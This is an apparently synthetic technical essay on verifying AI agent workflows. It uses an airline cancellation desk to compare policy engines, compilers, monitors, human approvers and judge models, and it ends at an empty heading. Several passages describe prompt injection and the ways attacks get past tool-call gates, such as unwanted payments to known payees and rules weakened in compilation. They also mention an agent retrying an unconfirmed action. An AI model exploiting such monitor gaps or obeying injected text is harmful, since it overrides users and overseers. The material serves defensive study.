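# Verifying structured AI workflows: what policy engines, compilers, people and other models can each check

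## What is being checked, and by whom

A structured AI workflow is a process with defined steps. A language model carries out some of the steps, and ordinary software passes data between them and calls tools. Companies use such workflows to answer customers, track invoices and ship code. The steps act on real systems, so a mistake can move money or expose private data, and whoever runs the workflow would like to know in advance what it cannot do. Someone therefore has to state a property, which is a claim about the workflow that is either true or false, such as "no refund goes out without approval". A checker then judges whether the claim is true. The checker may be a program, a person or a second model, and how useful its verdict is depends a good deal on how well the checker suits the property.

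### The software and the model inside it

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates workflows, in which the developer fixes the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model decides what to do next. An agent, meaning a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, can easily run as part of a workflow. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) recommends this arrangement, with ordinary code handling the control flow and calling the model only at steps that need reasoning. Within a step, the model may use whatever tool the task requires.

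An agent acts by issuing tool calls. A tool call is a request for software to carry out an action. It consists of a tool's name and arguments, such as `cancel_reservation` with a reservation number. The model only writes the request, and other code executes it, so a checker can intervene before the action is carried out.

Developers usually build workflows with a framework, a software library such as LangGraph or Microsoft's Agent Framework. The frameworks look different, but according to *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), they all construct a graph. Its nodes are the steps, which can be agents, tools, routers that select the next branch, loops, or human checkpoints where the run pauses for approval. Its edges carry data or hand over control, and several steps may also write to named slots of shared state. Most workflows also keep a log of each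 message, tool call and result.

Since the developer fixes the graph before anything runs, another program can extract it from the source code and analyse it. Chen and colleagues describe a research pipeline in which an "analyze" step passes its work to a "verify" step, and "verify" always passes it back. Each step is well-formed and the framework compiles the pipeline without an error, but the run never ends. The program can detect this without knowing what the models would write, because no edge leads out of the cycle.

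The model itself cannot be analyzed this way. Its reply to the same request can differ from one run to the next, and inspecting the very large set of learned numbers that make it up does not show what it will decide. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), which examines workflows on the automation platform n8n, likewise states that a workflow file can show how model output connects to outside actions and approval points but cannot prove what the model does with real inputs.

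Engineers can still constrain the output, test it or judge it. To constrain it, a few lines of code might accept one of three permitted reasons for a cancellation and reject everything else. Testing means running the step many times and counting how often it succeeds. Anthropic's guide to such tests, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. To judge the output, a person or another model looks at each reply as it is produced. An error that gets past all three checks can affect later steps. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the edges of the workflow graph as routes along which errors also travel. For example, if the first step misreads a reservation number, later steps will produce wrong results even when they work correctly.

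### An airline cancellation

An airline's service desk is a good test case because its rules are detailed and its mistakes cost money. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates one with 2,000 reservations, using one model as the service agent and another as the passenger. Under the written policy, any passenger may cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business passengers can still cancel, but economy and basic economy passengers need travel insurance that covers their reason. If the passenger has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must transfer the case to a human. Before changing anything, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. Refunds go to the original payment method.

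The cancellation tool does not check whether a passenger is entitled to cancel. The policy document leaves that check to the agent, and *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the policy in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, includes two warnings about this. One τ-bench passenger holds reservation JK9O19, a basic economy ticket booked 21 hours earlier. The rules forbid changing the flight but allow the passenger to cancel within the next three hours. If the agent gets the time wrong, the tool will not detect the error.

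Suppose an airline puts such an agent into a fixed workflow and adds two things that τ-bench lacks: a separate refund tool, and a staff member who approves refunds. The model reads the passenger's message and extracts the reservation number and the reason. Software fetches the booking record, and a router sends the case to a person if any flight on it has flown. If not, the model compares the case with the policy, tells the passenger what it is about to do and asks for a yes. The workflow pauses until a staff member approves. Then software cancels the booking and calls the refund tool with an amount, and the log keeps a record of the whole run. The airline might want to know whether each of the following is true:

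1. A check for flown flights precedes every cancellation.
2. The refund amount comes from the booking record.
3. Every path to the refund tool passes an approval step.
4. Passenger data reaches no outside address.
5. The process always finishes.
6. The passenger really confirmed.
7. The booking record is true.
8. The outcome is what the passenger wanted.

Passenger data could leak through a bug or through prompt injection, in which content the agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to redirect it. For example, a note in the booking record could tell the agent to send the passenger's details elsewhere. The process could fail to finish because of a loop like the one above or because nobody answers the approval request. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* recommends designing approval steps to handle timeouts and silence as well as yes and no.

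The source code and the log contain most of the information needed to check the order of the steps, the origin of the amount, the approval path, the flow of data and, sometimes, whether the process ends. They contain much less about what the passenger wanted and consented to, or about whether the record matches what happened at the airport. A checker that sees only the code and the log has to rely on someone else's account of those facts.

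### Four kinds of checker

A policy engine is a run-time monitor, software that checks each proposed action against fixed rules while the workflow runs and then allows or blocks it. In Cedar, a policy language with its own engine, the application submits a request that specifies who is acting, what action they want to take, on which resource, and in what context. The engine returns Allow if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. Otherwise, it returns Deny. For the airline, the request might be for this agent to call the refund tool on JK9O19, with a staff member's approval in the context.

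The engine can check the conversation only if other code turns it into data, so it matters where that data comes from. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate of this type for an airline agent. The gate receives only tool results and the passenger's own messages, so the agent cannot get a cancellation past it merely by claiming that the passenger agreed.

A compiler translates source code into a runnable program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules, for instance by passing text where a number belongs. A proof checker confirms every step of a formal proof that a program has some property. Both perform static checks, which examine the program, graph or plan before it runs and so can cover runs that have not happened yet. *interwhen* (2026) describes a case close to the airline's. A model turns a written refund rule into a small function that takes the order number, the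 payment source and the refund's destination, and the proof language Lean verifies the function in advance. The workflow then calls the function whenever the agent tries to cancel an order. A person still has to confirm that the formal version of the rule matches the written policy.

People check what they see on the screen. At an approval step, that may be a name, an amount and two buttons, and the person decides before the money moves. An auditor may have the full log, but only afterwards. A person can also phone the passenger and ask, which no other checker does by default.

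A second model can read the conversation itself. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), the second model receives the pending action, the policy and the message history before each call that would change data. It marks every requirement as met or not met, then either passes the call or blocks it with a short explanation for the agent. It can therefore check the wording of the passenger's "yes", but its verdict is also model output, which nobody can analyse the way they analyse a graph.

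Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, call a check made by program logic a gate and a check made by a model a judge. For both, they require that the verdict come from a component other than the one that produced the work, and that the controlling software enforce the verdict rather than return it as advice. An agent that rereads its own answer and approves it fails the first requirement, although Ro and colleagues count such self-criticism among their verifiers. The stricter usage seems better for refunds.

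Timing limits a check as much as the kind of checker does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checks made before, during and after a run. A check before the run can prevent all harm, but it needs the complete plan. A check on each proposed action works even when the agent plans as it goes, but it cannot cover actions the agent has yet to propose. A check of the finished log comes too late to stop an action such as a refund.

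### Terms for what a verdict is worth

A specification is the property written precisely enough for a checker to apply. For the flown-flight check, a first attempt might require that, before any call to `cancel_reservation`, a lookup of the same booking has returned a record with no flown segment. This would still let the agent cancel a flown flight if the plane left after the lookup but before the passenger confirmed. A better specification would limit the age of the record, but someone at the airline would have to choose the number of minutes, and no checker would detect a bad choice. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a test suite for agent safety, acknowledges the same limit in its own audit: when two separate programs agree on every case, this shows that both follow the written specification, but not that the specification expresses the intended property.

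A checker is sound if it never passes something that violates the property, so no unapproved refund gets through. It is complete if it never rejects something that satisfies the property, so no approved refund gets stuck. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that blocks every refund is sound and one that allows every refund is complete. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer writes in Communications of the ACM that achieving both is theoretically impossible for any sufficiently interesting problem, and that both terms depend on a human decision about what counts as a violation. A bank's refusal of an honest purchase is a false alarm if the aim is to stop fraud, but a violation if the aim is that customers can always spend their own money. An airline and its passengers could disagree about refunds in the same way.

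Most real checkers are neither sound nor complete, so they have to be judged by their error rates. The miss rate is the share of real violations that the checker lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. Suppose a second model checks 1,000 refund requests, and in 50 of them the passenger never actually confirmed. If the model passes 5 of those 50, its miss rate is 10%. If it blocks 19 of the 950 good requests, its false-alarm rate is 2%. It has then blocked 64 requests (45 bad and 19 good), so about 30% of the requests it blocked were good. If the two error rates stay the same, this percentage rises as violations become rarer.

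The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a verdict to be reliable. When a policy engine reports that a refund had approval, the trusted base includes the engine, the rules, the login system that identified the approver, and the absence of any other route to the payment system. It also includes easily overlooked details, such as how the engine handles errors. The policy engine Cedar skips a rule if evaluating it produces an error. The airline might permit cancellations in general but forbid them when a segment has flown. If a booking record lacks the field for flown segments, the "forbid" rule fails with an error, the "permit" rule still applies, and Cedar returns Allow. Cedar reports the error alongside the decision, so the airline's own software can catch the problem if it is written to check for errors.

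### The process and its result

A check can examine the process, meaning which calls were made, in what order and with whose approval, or the result, meaning the state of things afterwards. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent that finishes by telling the user the flight is booked. That message is part of the transcript, while the result is whether a reservation exists in the database.

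Checking an agent's result and checking its process can catch different errors. τ-bench scores an agent mainly by comparing the final database with the expected one, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could get full marks after processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, because the database would be the same. The airline's workflow could perform every step in order, with the right approval and the right amount, and still pay a passenger who had taken the flight, because the record was wrong. For a refund task, Anthropic therefore sketches a mixed set of tests. Code confirms that the ticket was resolved, the refund was processed, the customer's identity was verified and the amount was $100 or less, while a model grades how clearly the agent explained the resolution.

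Even such a mixture measures success against what its designers wrote down. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy in a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic says its solution was better for the user than the one the test expected.

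## What monitors and compilers can decide in principle

Some of the airline's eight properties cannot be checked by any run-time monitor or compiler, however well built. Computer scientists proved the main limits decades before language models used tools. The proofs start from a precise description of a run.

### Safety and liveness

A trace is the record of one run as a sequence of states or actions. An airline trace might be a lookup of JK9O19, a question to the passenger, a "yes", a staff approval, a cancellation and a refund. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat every trace as infinite by repeating the last state forever if the program stops. They define a property as a set of traces, and a program has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

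A safety property rules out some "bad thing". The bad thing must happen at an identifiable point, and nothing that comes later can repair it. Formally, P is a safety property if every trace σ outside P has a finite beginning σ[..i] that no continuation β can bring back into P:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σ[..i]β ∉ P

Property 3, that every path to the refund tool passes through an approval step, is a safety property of the runs. If the workflow issues a refund without approval, the trace up to that call is enough to prove the violation, and a later approval does not undo it.

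A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. P is a liveness property if every finite trace α has some continuation that lands in P:

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

Property 5, that the process always finishes, is of this kind. A workflow that has waited three weeks for an approval may still finish tomorrow, so no log, however long, is enough by itself to prove that it never will. Adding a deadline, as in "the process finishes within 24 hours", makes it a safety property, because the trace shows the failure as soon as the 24 hours are over.

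Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every trace except those in S but not in P. The intersection of S and L is then P. L must be a liveness property, because if some finite beginning had no continuation in L, removing all its continuations from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P. For the airline, "approved refunds go out and no others do" splits into "no unapproved refund goes out" and "every approved refund eventually goes out". Making this split before choosing a checker helps, because a monitor may be able to enforce only one of the two properties.

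### Monitors that watch and halt

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asks what a monitor can enforce if it sees each step just before it happens and can respond only by stopping the program. The answer is safety properties and nothing else, and the argument is short:

1. The monitor sees a single run, so it has to apply a test that each run passes or fails on its own, whatever other runs the program might have produced.
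2. It has no information about future steps. If the run so far is unacceptable as it stands, the monitor must stop it now, even if a later step would have put things right, because the program might end before reaching that step. Rejecting a beginning therefore means rejecting all its continuations.
3. Any rejection has to come after a finite number of steps.

Every run that the monitor rejects therefore has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

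Schneider describes such monitors as security automata, small machines with a set of states and a list of the steps each state permits. One example has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and forbids a program to send messages in the second. An automaton for property 3 would start in a state that forbids refunds and leave it when a staff member approves a refund for the booking. After the refund it would have to return to the starting state, or a single approval would cover any number of refunds. Several automata can run together and enforce all their rules, so the airline can write its rules one at a time.

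A monitor that prevents wrong actions by halting a system cannot make the system take a required action. Another of Schneider's automata forbids a seller to do anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. Similarly, a monitor could forbid the airline's agent to do anything after a cancellation except issue the refund, and the passenger might still never receive it.

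Monitors cannot enforce every safety property either, because they cannot stop time. If the airline promises that nobody waits more than 24 hours for an approval, halting the workflow in the 23rd hour does not end the wait. A monitor can, however, guarantee property 5 by stopping every run after 50 steps, provided that being stopped counts as finishing and that no step hangs. This enforces a stricter safety property, so it also stops runs that would have finished properly at step 51.

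### Monitors that change actions

Schneider also considers a monitor that tells the program it has refused a step and lets the program try another, and concludes that this does not enlarge the set of enforceable properties. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker went further with edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress, insert or replace actions. If the agent requests a refund of $480 and the booking record lists $408, an edit automaton can drop the call and issue one for $408. A halting monitor could also enforce property 2, that the amount comes from the record, because it is a safety property, but the passenger would then receive no refund.

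In theory, an edit automaton can enforce more rules than a halting monitor because it can hold actions back. Suppose the airline wants a cancellation and its refund to happen together or not at all. A trace that ends just after the cancellation violates this rule, but adding the refund repairs the violation, so the rule is not a safety property. A halting monitor would have to stop every run at the cancellation, whereas an edit automaton can withhold the cancellation until the agent requests an approved refund, and then release both.

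This works only if the action can wait. An agent that needs the result of a lookup before it can continue will get stuck if the monitor withholds the lookup. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), describe a related timing problem. A program announces it has finished with a shared resource, and a service gives the resource to another program. If the first program then uses it again, a monitor can detect the violation, but two programs now have the resource and the service cannot take it back from either. A refund that has already reached the passenger's bank is similarly too late to stop. Hamlen and colleagues therefore treat Schneider's class as an upper bound. The policies a real monitor can enforce also depend on which interventions it has and whether they come early enough.

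### Why compilers reject good programs

Schneider's result does not apply to compilers and proof checkers, because they examine the program itself and can reason about all its possible runs. They face a different limit. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice's theorem covers only what programs do, so a compiler can still check properties of how they are written, such as the number of lines.

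No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever issue an unapproved refund. Suppose one could. Any program Q that has nothing to do with refunds can be extended to issue an unapproved refund after Q finishes. The extended program issues that refund exactly when Q finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any such Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

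A static checker that always gives an answer must therefore pass some bad programs, reject some good ones, or accept only programs in a restricted language. Designers who want soundness choose between the last two. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a checker for "the program eventually finishes" that accepts only programs that finish within 100 steps. It never passes a program that runs forever, but it rejects one that needs 101 steps. A compiler's type checker may also reject a good program because of a faulty line in a branch that never runs. Restricting the language can make the question decidable. For instance, a program can check property 3 on a finite workflow graph by searching for a path that avoids the approval step, although it may find one that the real code never takes.

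This theory can also cover a workflow that contains a language model. Hamlen and colleagues represent a program as a deterministic machine and put everything unpredictable, including user input and random choices, on a separate input tape. One can treat the model's replies as part of that tape. A static check then has to hold for every reply the model could write, so checking does not require predicting the model's behaviour.

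### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen and colleagues use this machine to compare three ways of enforcing a policy. Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable properties, those for which some procedure always gives a yes or no answer in finite time. "The program finishes within 100 steps" is decidable because a checker can run the program for 100 steps on every possible input.

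Monitors can enforce only co-recursively enumerable properties. For each of these, some procedure eventually rejects every program that violates the property but may run forever on a program that satisfies it. These properties include everything that static analysis can enforce, because a monitor could run the static check as soon as the program loads. They also include "the program never issues an unapproved refund", which no static check can decide for all programs. A monitor can enforce this property because it only has to step in when the program is about to issue such a refund.

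A program rewriter changes the program before it runs. The new program must satisfy the policy, and if the original already did, the new one must behave equivalently. Rewriters can build a monitor into the program, but they can also enforce some policies that no monitor can, because they never have to decide whether the original program violated the policy. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a file whose existence must stay secret. Deciding whether a program would behave differently without the file is too hard for a monitor, but a rewriter can make every directory listing omit it. For property 4, that passenger data reaches no outside address, a rewriter could likewise give each step that contacts outsiders a copy of the booking without the passenger's details. Steps that never used those details would work as before. Under one natural definition of equivalence, however, no rewriter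 can enforce the policy "the program finishes on at least one input".

In theory, then, monitors are more powerful than compilers. I would not give that ranking much weight for the airline, and Hamlen and colleagues also warn against doing so.

 

A static check finds the fault before the workflow runs, whereas a monitor may find it halfway through a transaction, leaving someone to reverse the first half. The comparison also assumes that both checkers have the same information. If a monitor in front of the refund tool receives only tool calls while the compiler has the source code, each may be able to enforce something the other cannot.

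### Properties that need more than one run

Property 4 is harder than it looks. A monitor can search outgoing messages for a passport number, but data can also leak through its influence on a message that does not contain it. Suppose the workflow notifies a partner hotel after each cancellation, and the passenger's reason for cancelling is secret. Two runs differ only in that reason:

| | Reason (secret) | Message to the hotel |
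|---|---|---|
| Run A | Illness | "Release the room, waive the fee" |
| Run B | Change of plans | "Release the room, charge the fee" |

Neither message mentions health, but anyone at the hotel who knows the rule can infer the illness from the waived fee. A workflow that waives the fee for everyone can also produce exactly the same events as run A, but it reveals nothing about the reason. A monitor that sees only run A therefore cannot determine which workflow produced it.

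*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a claim about the whole set of runs a system can produce. Its main example is noninterference, defined by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, which requires that deleting every command from users with high clearance would not change anything that users with low clearance observe. Another example is a claim about the mean response time over all runs. A claim about a checker's miss rate is also a hyperproperty.

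For some hyperproperties, two finite runs are enough to prove a violation. The hotel messages are an example if the workflow is deterministic. In such cases, an engineer can combine the program with a copy of itself, give both the same public inputs but different secrets, and check that their public outputs agree. That agreement is an ordinary safety property of the combined program. Clarkson and Schneider extend the method to violations that involve any fixed number of runs.

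A language model complicates the comparison, because its messages may differ between two runs by chance. A looser definition, generalized noninterference, allows for this. It requires that, for any two runs, the system must also be able to produce a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. No finite collection of runs can show that a system violates this requirement, because the missing third run might still occur. The definition also ignores probabilities. If the workflow waived the fee for 99% of ill passengers and 1% of the others, it could satisfy the requirement even though the hotel could almost always infer whether a passenger was ill.

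Schneider points out that monitors meant to stop such leaks enforce something stricter. The airline could forbid all outside messages once the agent has read a passenger's reason, but this would also block the harmless workflow that waives every fee. Systems that track data flow can be more selective. Blocking runs can never break a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty, such as the requirement that the possible outputs be the same whatever the secret is. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that meets this requirement by choosing unpredictably whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Blocking every run except those that output the secret bit makes the program leak it every time.

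### Properties that no event records

All these theorems assume that someone can write the property in terms of events the checker can observe. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one. For the same reason, a monitor on refunds has to cover every route to the payment system, including any separate page staff use.

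Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a checker that lacks the computing power to detect a violation from one that cannot observe the relevant events. A better checker may solve the first problem, but no checker can solve the second using the same events. Property 8, that the outcome is what the passenger wanted, has the second problem. Two passengers could read the same details, type "yes" and receive the same refund, even though one wanted to cancel and the other thought the agent was moving the flight to another day. Their traces are identical, so any checker that works from the trace must give both the same verdict, and it will be wrong about one of them.

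The airline can replace the property with one about events, such as "the passenger typed yes after the agent displayed the booking and the amount". A monitor can enforce this rule, which would probably prevent many mistakes, but the monitor would pass both of these passengers. A phone call would add another event, the passenger's spoken answer, and the airline would have to decide how much to rely on that answer.

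## Rules enforced at each tool call of an airline agent

An airline writes its rules in English for staff, so someone has to turn each sentence into a test that software can apply to a tool call before a monitor can enforce it. Yu and colleagues built NOMOS, a compiler that uses a language model for part of this work. They tested the resulting gate on the airline and retail service desks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and report in unusual detail where the rules went wrong.

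### From a policy document to a gate

NOMOS turns a policy into a list of rules. Each rule has an identifier, a type, a condition, the tools it guards and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks a guarded call while its condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks the call until its condition holds. The compiler makes four passes:

1. Parse: ordinary code splits the policy document into clauses.
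2. Extract: a language model reads the clauses and proposes rules of the form "block when ...", picking each condition from a fixed list. It does this five times, and a later vote discards proposals that only a minority of the runs produced.
3. Resolve: ordinary code compares each proposed rule with the list of tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects rules that could not work.
4. Materialize: the compiler writes out the remaining rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

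The fixed list makes the model's task much easier. A person prepares the conditions for each domain (34 in total across airline, retail and telecom), and each comes with code that evaluates it. For cancellations, the model only had to pick the condition `cancellation_ineligible` and attach it to `cancel_reservation`. The condition's code applies the 24-hour limit and looks up the cabin and the insurance.

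The gate checks each tool call against tool results and the customer's own messages, not the agent's claims. Each check takes a few microseconds and no model call. PolicyGuard instead has a second model read the conversation, which takes one model call for every proposed change.

Suppose the agent calls `cancel_reservation` for JK9O19, the basic economy ticket booked 21 hours earlier. The gate checks the three of the ten airline rules that apply to this tool. No segment may have flown, at least one permitted ground for cancelling must apply, and the passenger must have said yes. Booking within the last 24 hours is a permitted ground, so the call goes through if the passenger has said yes. Four hours later, the same call would fail for a passenger without insurance. The agent would receive an error with the rule's name and policy sentence, and could then try something else.

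Each confirmation by the passenger covers one attempt. In one recorded run, a passenger confirmed a booking, the call failed because of a data-format error, and the agent tried again without asking. The gate blocked the second attempt, and the agent apologised and handed the passenger to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this because a retry can differ from what the passenger approved, though this passenger presumably just wanted the booking.

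Missing facts are a bigger worry. When a fact is missing, a precondition that depends on it blocks the call, but a forbidden rule that depends on it lets the call pass, much as Cedar skips a "forbid" rule that produces an error. Nine of the ten airline rules are forbidden rules, including the ones on flown segments and on grounds for cancelling.

### Rules that cannot work

The model proposed 79 airline rules and 53 retail rules. The Resolve pass repaired or rejected 29 of the airline rules (36.7%) and 7 of the retail rules (13.2%) because they could not have worked as written.

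The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation, by looking them up by email address or by name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookups that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past its first step. The compiler has a table of which tools can satisfy each condition, and it used this table to remove the two lookups from the rule and leave the rest in place. The same fault appeared in 4 of the 53 retail proposals.

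The airline proposals had other faults. Eleven guarded all tools at once, and the compiler could not narrow them down. Eight read an argument that the guarded tool does not accept. Five depended on a condition that no airline tool could satisfy, such as authentication. Another five required the passenger's confirmation for read-only steps, such as checking a flight's status.

These percentages count the same mistake more than once if the model repeated it across its five runs. After merging duplicates and taking the vote, the compiler kept ten airline rules and five retail rules. Yu and colleagues also drew a fresh set of proposals and switched the checks off. Eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, including a rule that would have refused all 14 airline tools.

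The test that caught the authentication rule checks one rule at a time. Two rules can each pass it and still block each other if each guards the lookup that the other needs. Yu and colleagues chose not to use the solvers that other projects use to analyse whole rule sets, and their checks don't detect this conflict.

A well-formed rule can also do the opposite of what the policy intends. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Nothing in the tool list reveals this mistake. Yu and colleagues found it by replaying the rule over old transcripts in which the agent had solved the task without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Any company with a log of past conversations can run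 this test with little effort.

### Violations before and after

Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules by hand to count violations, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, because a gate measured by its own rules would look perfect. The agent was Gemma-4-26B, a small open model.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls that reached the tools | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
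| Violations among them | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Attempts the gate refused | – | 226 | – | 208 |
| Tasks solved, average trial | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks solved in every trial (airline 5, retail 4) | 20.0% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.8% |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the gate as without it. A gate that refused everything would have no violations either, so the violation rate needs to be read together with task success, which rose. The rise is statistically significant when success means completing a task two, three or four times in a row, but not once or five times. Yu and colleagues explain the rise by noting that an ineligible cancellation leaves the database wrong, which fails the task, whereas a refusal lets the agent try something else. Task success fell slightly on retail, but the drop could be due to chance.

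Task success is weaker evidence here than it looks. When Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, its changes fell from 413 to 28 over 250 runs, while its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. At least 89 of the 117 successful runs changed nothing. The right outcome in many of these airline tasks must therefore be to leave the booking alone, and a gate that mostly refuses will do well on them. The retail result is more reassuring, because the agent stayed almost as active and violations still fell by more than three quarters.

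The baseline also depends on how one reads the confirmation rule. The counts above assume that every change needs its own yes. If one yes may cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the rate without a gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8% for airline and from 30.8% to 13.6% for retail. With the gate, the rates are 2.6% for airline and 5.3% for retail.

Replaying the compiled rules over the runs without a gate gives an approximate miss rate. The compiled rules would have let through 6 of the 234 airline calls that the hand-written rules forbid (2.6%) and 37 of the 190 such retail calls (19%). Most of the retail misses come from clauses that the compiler never turned into the right rule. For instance, no compiled retail rule checks where a refund goes. The airline in the running example promises refunds to the original payment method, and none of the ten airline rules would check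 that either.

A closer audit of the transcripts found four cabin upgrades that the airline gate had wrongly refused. The policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and the compiler attached it to the tool that changes flights. The same tool also changes the cabin, and the policy lets basic economy passengers upgrade if they keep their flights. The hand-written rules contain the same mistake and agree with all 228 of the gate's refusals, so comparing the gate with them shows no false alarms.

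### Attacks that pass the gate

Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS against prompt injection, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in content the agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote one page of policy for each of its four settings: banking, Slack, travel and office work. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In banking, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of 288 pairs without the gate and in none with it. The agent still tried to use the attacker's account or password in 122 pairs, and the gate blocked every attempt.

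In 8 of the 288 pairs, however, the agent sent an unwanted payment to someone the user had paid before. The attacker had asked for a transaction that mentioned a friend's account number, and the agent paid the friend. One rule allows payments to anyone the user has named or who appears in the transaction history. Another requires that the user asked for the change, but its code treats any payment to a known payee as requested. The user lost money even though the attacker gained nothing. With Llama as the agent, such payments totaled $41,250 across 11 of 140 pairs. An attacker might also become a known payee by sending the user a small payment. AgentDojo's attacks cannot do this, so the results don't measure that risk.

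An attacker can achieve some goals without a tool call. In one travel attack, the goal is only to get the agent to recommend a particular hotel, and this attack accounts for four of the five successful attacks in that setting. Similarly, an airline's gate on tool calls could not stop the agent from promising a passenger a refund that the policy does not allow.

The fifth travel attack got through because a compiled rule was weaker than the policy clause it came from. The policy allowed calendar events only if the user had requested their title and participants. The compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, and this user had asked for an email, so the gate let the agent create the attacker's event. Another extraction from the same policy produced a stricter rule that would have blocked it. How strict an airline's rule is may therefore depend on which extraction it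 keeps.

### The cost to legitimate work

With no attack under way, the gate lowered the share of tasks the agent completed in all four settings:

| Setting | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The travel and banking losses could be due to chance, but the other two could not. Most of the loss comes from the rule that stops most of the attacks. This rule lets the agent act only on people, links and addresses that the user has named. For example, a Slack user might ask the agent to summarise the article Bob posted. The gate blocks this because the link is in Bob's message, not in the request, and an attacker's link would arrive the same way. In banking, the gate also blocks a user's request to pay a bill when the account number appears only in the bill.

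Such a rule would probably interfere little with cancellations, because passengers usually give their own reservation number. But the address for the notice to the partner hotel comes from the booking record, so the airline would have to decide which fields of that record the gate may treat as trusted, and then make sure that outsiders cannot write to them.

### Gates written by hand

Programmers can instead write the rules themselves. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four gates for the same airline desk, each a short function that reads the proposed call and the database. With the inexpensive model GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second round with new random seeds and three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. Without the gates, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an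 error.

They then compared every refusal with the benchmark's reference solution. A refusal was correct if the reference solution also avoids that change. The audit included a fifth gate, for basic economy, that they had tried and left out of the final four:

| Gate | Refusals | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 |
| Read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
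| Basic economy | 18 | 15 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 |

Rules written by people can be wrong, as the baggage gate was 40 times out of 42. Almost all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. It was especially useful when the passenger lied, as in one task where the passenger tries to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gated agent handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, compared with at most 1 of 16 without the gates, because the gate checked the database instead of relying on the passenger's account. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a similar gate on the same airline desk refused 33 calls and raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. Ineligible cancellations were the largest group of refused calls, with 14.

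If a gate crashes, the tool call goes ahead, which avoids false alarms but seems a poor choice for refunds. An agent also may not know what to do after a refusal, which is one of several ways that blocking can leave a task unfinished. In one task, the gate kept refusing the agent's calls, and the agent never found a permitted route.

Reddy and colleagues also tried gates on the retail desk, where the tools already enforce many of their own rules. Successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37 of 64. The drop could be chance, and they trace most of it to a bug in their gate. They conclude that a gate adds little where the tool does its own checking. An airline that controls the code of `cancel_reservation` could put the eligibility test there, so that every call to the tool is tested.

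When Yu and colleagues enforced their own 16 hand-written rules, the agent solved 42.8% of the airline tasks, compared with 47.6% under the compiled rules. With only 50 tasks, it is hard to say which rules are better.

### Engines that remember earlier calls

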